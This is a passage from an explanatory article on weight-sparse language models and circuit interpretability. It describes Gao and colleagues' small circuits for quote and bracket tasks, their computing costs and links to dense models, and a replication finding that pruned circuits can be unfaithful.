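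They then trained masks to find circuits for 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

In one task, a model must end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early MLP block detects opening quotes, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its nodes include individual neurons, attention channels and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream.

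The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in total, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use. An analyst could follow those 32 to see what else these parts do, which is hopeless in a dense model. But the main channels for counting nested brackets have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues report that some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks.

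#### Cost and relevance to dense models

Sparse models need 100–1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models to reach the ability of the best dense ones.

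There is some evidence that the findings also apply to dense models. The bracket circuit averages a signal over the whole prompt, so it should fail on very long lists. It does, and dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. The dense models may use the same method, although a different method might have the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to match an existing four-layer dense one, together with bridges that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and neither experiment tests whether two tasks share a part in the dense model.

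Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to interpret. On their strictest measure, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a rule that held on new text. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned vision transformers and found that their circuits contained fewer weights only because the models had fewer weights overall. The circuits made up at least as large a share of the models' weights after pruning as before.

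#### Small circuits can still be wrong

The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. It also found that the pruning method could produce circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. In the normal version of one task, the model had to follow a name with "he" or "she". In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on the nonsense version. The normal version needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

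Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original model. An analyst who compares roles across tasks should therefore measure them in the original model.

Another test shows why new prompts matter even for a small, readable circuit. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The author ran the pruning 100 times on prompts in which one name was male and the other female, so choosing the opposite of the second name also worked. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs, but many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it 81% on average on those prompts. The author blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. Gao and colleagues replaced deleted activations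 with their mean, whereas the replication mostly used zero because it gave smaller circuits. The author now thinks the mean might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes.
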